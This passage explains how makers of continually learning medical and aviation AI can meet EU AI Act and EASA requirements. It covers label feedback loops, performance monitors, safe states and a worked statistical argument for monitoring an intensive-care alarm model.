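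The intensive-care alarm could easily have such a loop. The alarm sounds, a nurse treats the patient, and the patient's blood pressure never falls. The record shows an alarm without instability, so an automatic labelling program marks the alarm as false. After training on many such records, the model stops sounding the alarm for the kind of patients it had been helping. To prevent this, the maker could ask clinicians to label each case from the signals recorded before treatment, and record which version of the model was running.

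The Act also allows for changes that the maker determined in advance. A "substantial modification" is a change that the maker did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The instructions for use must describe any changes to the system and its performance that the maker planned at that assessment. A maker that retrains in batches can describe each kind of update, but for a learner that changes at every step it can only give a range, such as a gain within 20 percent of nominal.

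High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications. A monitor that checks whether the learner stays within the approved range could supply part of this record. If the learner leaves the range, the log records when the system stopped behaving as assumed in the original assessment.

After sale, makers must collect and review experience from use to identify any need for corrective action. A recital reproduced by AI Act Explorer says this monitoring is key to dealing with risks from systems that keep learning. The recital also calls for makers to report serious incidents, such as deaths, to the authorities.

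The Act comes closest to a numerical standard in its rules on testing. Before testing, makers must define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The Act gives no values for these, and the articles on testing, logging and oversight set no detection rate for a monitor in service. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which might eventually provide such a rate.

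The rules on human oversight also leave engineers to decide what counts as a safe state. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, people overseeing a system must be able to stop it in such a state. A program that sorts X-rays can stop, and radiologists will read the images in the order they arrived. Stopping an intensive-care alarm could leave patients unwatched, so its safe state has to include a fallback. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust, but does not require them in every case.

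Some makers do not yet know which of these duties will apply to them. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements there.

### Aircraft and their operating conditions

Few of the AI Act's articles apply directly to aviation products. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is instead preparing its own rules in response to the Act's high-risk requirements. It published its first proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people or works together with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular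 areas of aviation.

The first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning. These terms describe whether training examples come with correct answers. A network trained by supervised learning can be frozen before flight or keep learning during it, so the terms alone do not show how EASA would treat learning in flight.

In a 2026 paper on its approach, EASA includes configuration control in the evidence it expects. This means knowing exactly which version of a system each aircraft carries. That general requirement is much easier to meet with a frozen model, because engineers can test its one set of parameters and then install it unchanged on every aircraft. A controller that updates its parameters 20 times a second goes through 72,000 sets an hour, and two aircraft with different flight histories will soon have different parameters.

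The maker of an adaptive aircraft controller could rely on run-time assurance. The maker would keep the learning rule, output limits, monitors and fallback under configuration control, and treat the changing parameters as untrusted data. The maker would still have to persuade EASA that the fixed parts are enough to keep the aircraft safe.

EASA also asks for evidence that the system works safely within its declared operational domain, the conditions in which its maker says it can be used, and it lists performance monitoring as part of that evidence. The F-15's limits on altitude, speed and angle of attack were a simple monitor for such a domain. But separate limits can miss untested combinations. Mach 0.95, 15,000 feet and a 12-degree angle of attack are each within the F-15's limits, so a range check would accept all three together even if nobody had tested that combination. A novelty detector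 fitted to the tested conditions could flag it.

Before a monitor can check the domain, engineers have to express it in quantities the aircraft can measure. "Moderate turbulence", for example, could become a limit on how sharply vertical acceleration varies over ten seconds. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system's operation into evidence about its learning component. Werner calls defining these domains and tracing the links between them a key remaining challenge.

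### A worked argument for an intensive-care alarm

Suppose a company retrains an intensive-care alarm model every three months. The figures below are invented.

The claim is that each version in service detects at least 87 percent of onsets of instability at every hospital that uses it. The original version detected 90 percent.

*Invariants:*

1. Sensitivity is never more than 3 percentage points below the original version's.
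2. An alarm sounds whenever measured blood oxygen stays below 80 percent for 30 seconds, whatever the model's output. Fixed code enforces this rule.

A program can check the second invariant continuously, but the first is a statistical property that engineers can only estimate from many patients. The company therefore needs several monitors:

| Monitor | Evidence that it works | Response to an alarm |
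|---|---|---|
| Release test on stored onsets | Number of onsets, and the largest loss of sensitivity that the result leaves plausible | Keep the current version |
| Check on the oxygen rule | Tests with recorded and simulated signals, including loose sensors | Sound a separate bedside alarm |
| Comparison of inputs with fixed reference data | Replay of old records with known changes, such as new sensors | Collect labels at that hospital and look for the cause |
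| Monthly review of patient records | Calculated chance of detecting a given fall in sensitivity | Restore an earlier version or switch to the fallback |

To choose between the two responses in the last row, the company should run the original model on the same reviewed records. If the original still detects 90 percent of onsets, restoring an earlier version should help. If it now does badly too, the hospital needs to fall back on the fixed limits and closer observation by staff while the company investigates.

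For the release test, suppose the new version detects 1 percentage point fewer onsets than the original, and the two versions disagree on 6 percent of onsets. With 1,000 stored onsets, the standard error of the difference is about 0.77 points. The one-sided 95 percent limit on the loss is 1 + 1.645 × 0.77, or about 2.3 points, so the version passes. With only 200 onsets and the same observed loss, the limit is about 3.8 points, so the version fails.

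The monthly review needs a similar calculation. Clinicians examine randomly chosen records at one hospital, including those of patients for whom no alarm sounded, until they find 20 onsets. If one record in ten contains an onset, they need about 200 records. The review raises an alarm if the model missed at least five of the 20. At the original sensitivity, this happens by chance in about 4 percent of months, or roughly once every two years.

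If sensitivity falls to 80 percent, the model misses twice as many onsets as before. The review has a 37 percent chance of detecting this in any one month and a 75 percent chance within three months, by which time the next version is due. To learn how weak this check is, the authority would have to ask for its detection rate, not just how often the company checks.

Pooling the records of five hospitals gives 100 onsets a month. With an alarm at 16 misses, the false-alarm rate is still about 4 percent. The pooled review has an 87 percent chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity to 80 percent at all five hospitals, but only about a 14 percent chance if sensitivity falls at just one, which is lower than in that hospital's own review. Since the claim covers every hospital, the company needs the local reviews as well as the pooled one, and probably larger local samples.

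No monitor checks the assumption that clinicians identify onsets correctly. Suppose 1,000 onsets occur and the reviewers overlook 100 subtle ones. If the model detects 810 of the 900 they recognise, its measured sensitivity is 90 percent. But if it detects only 10 of the 100 subtle ones, its true sensitivity is 82 percent and the claim is false.

The release test and the monthly review would both miss this error because they use the same kind of label. Retraining would reinforce it by teaching the model that subtle onsets are normal. The input comparison uses no labels, but it doesn't measure sensitivity. FDA raises this problem when it asks whether errors in the reference standard are independent of the device's errors or tend to occur in the same cases.

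The company can test the assumption outside the running system. Once a year, a second panel could re-examine a random sample of records, including those the first reviewers labelled stable, using laboratory results and later outcomes that those reviewers did not see. Without such a study, the company can claim only that the model detects at least 87 percent of the onsets that its reviewers recognise.
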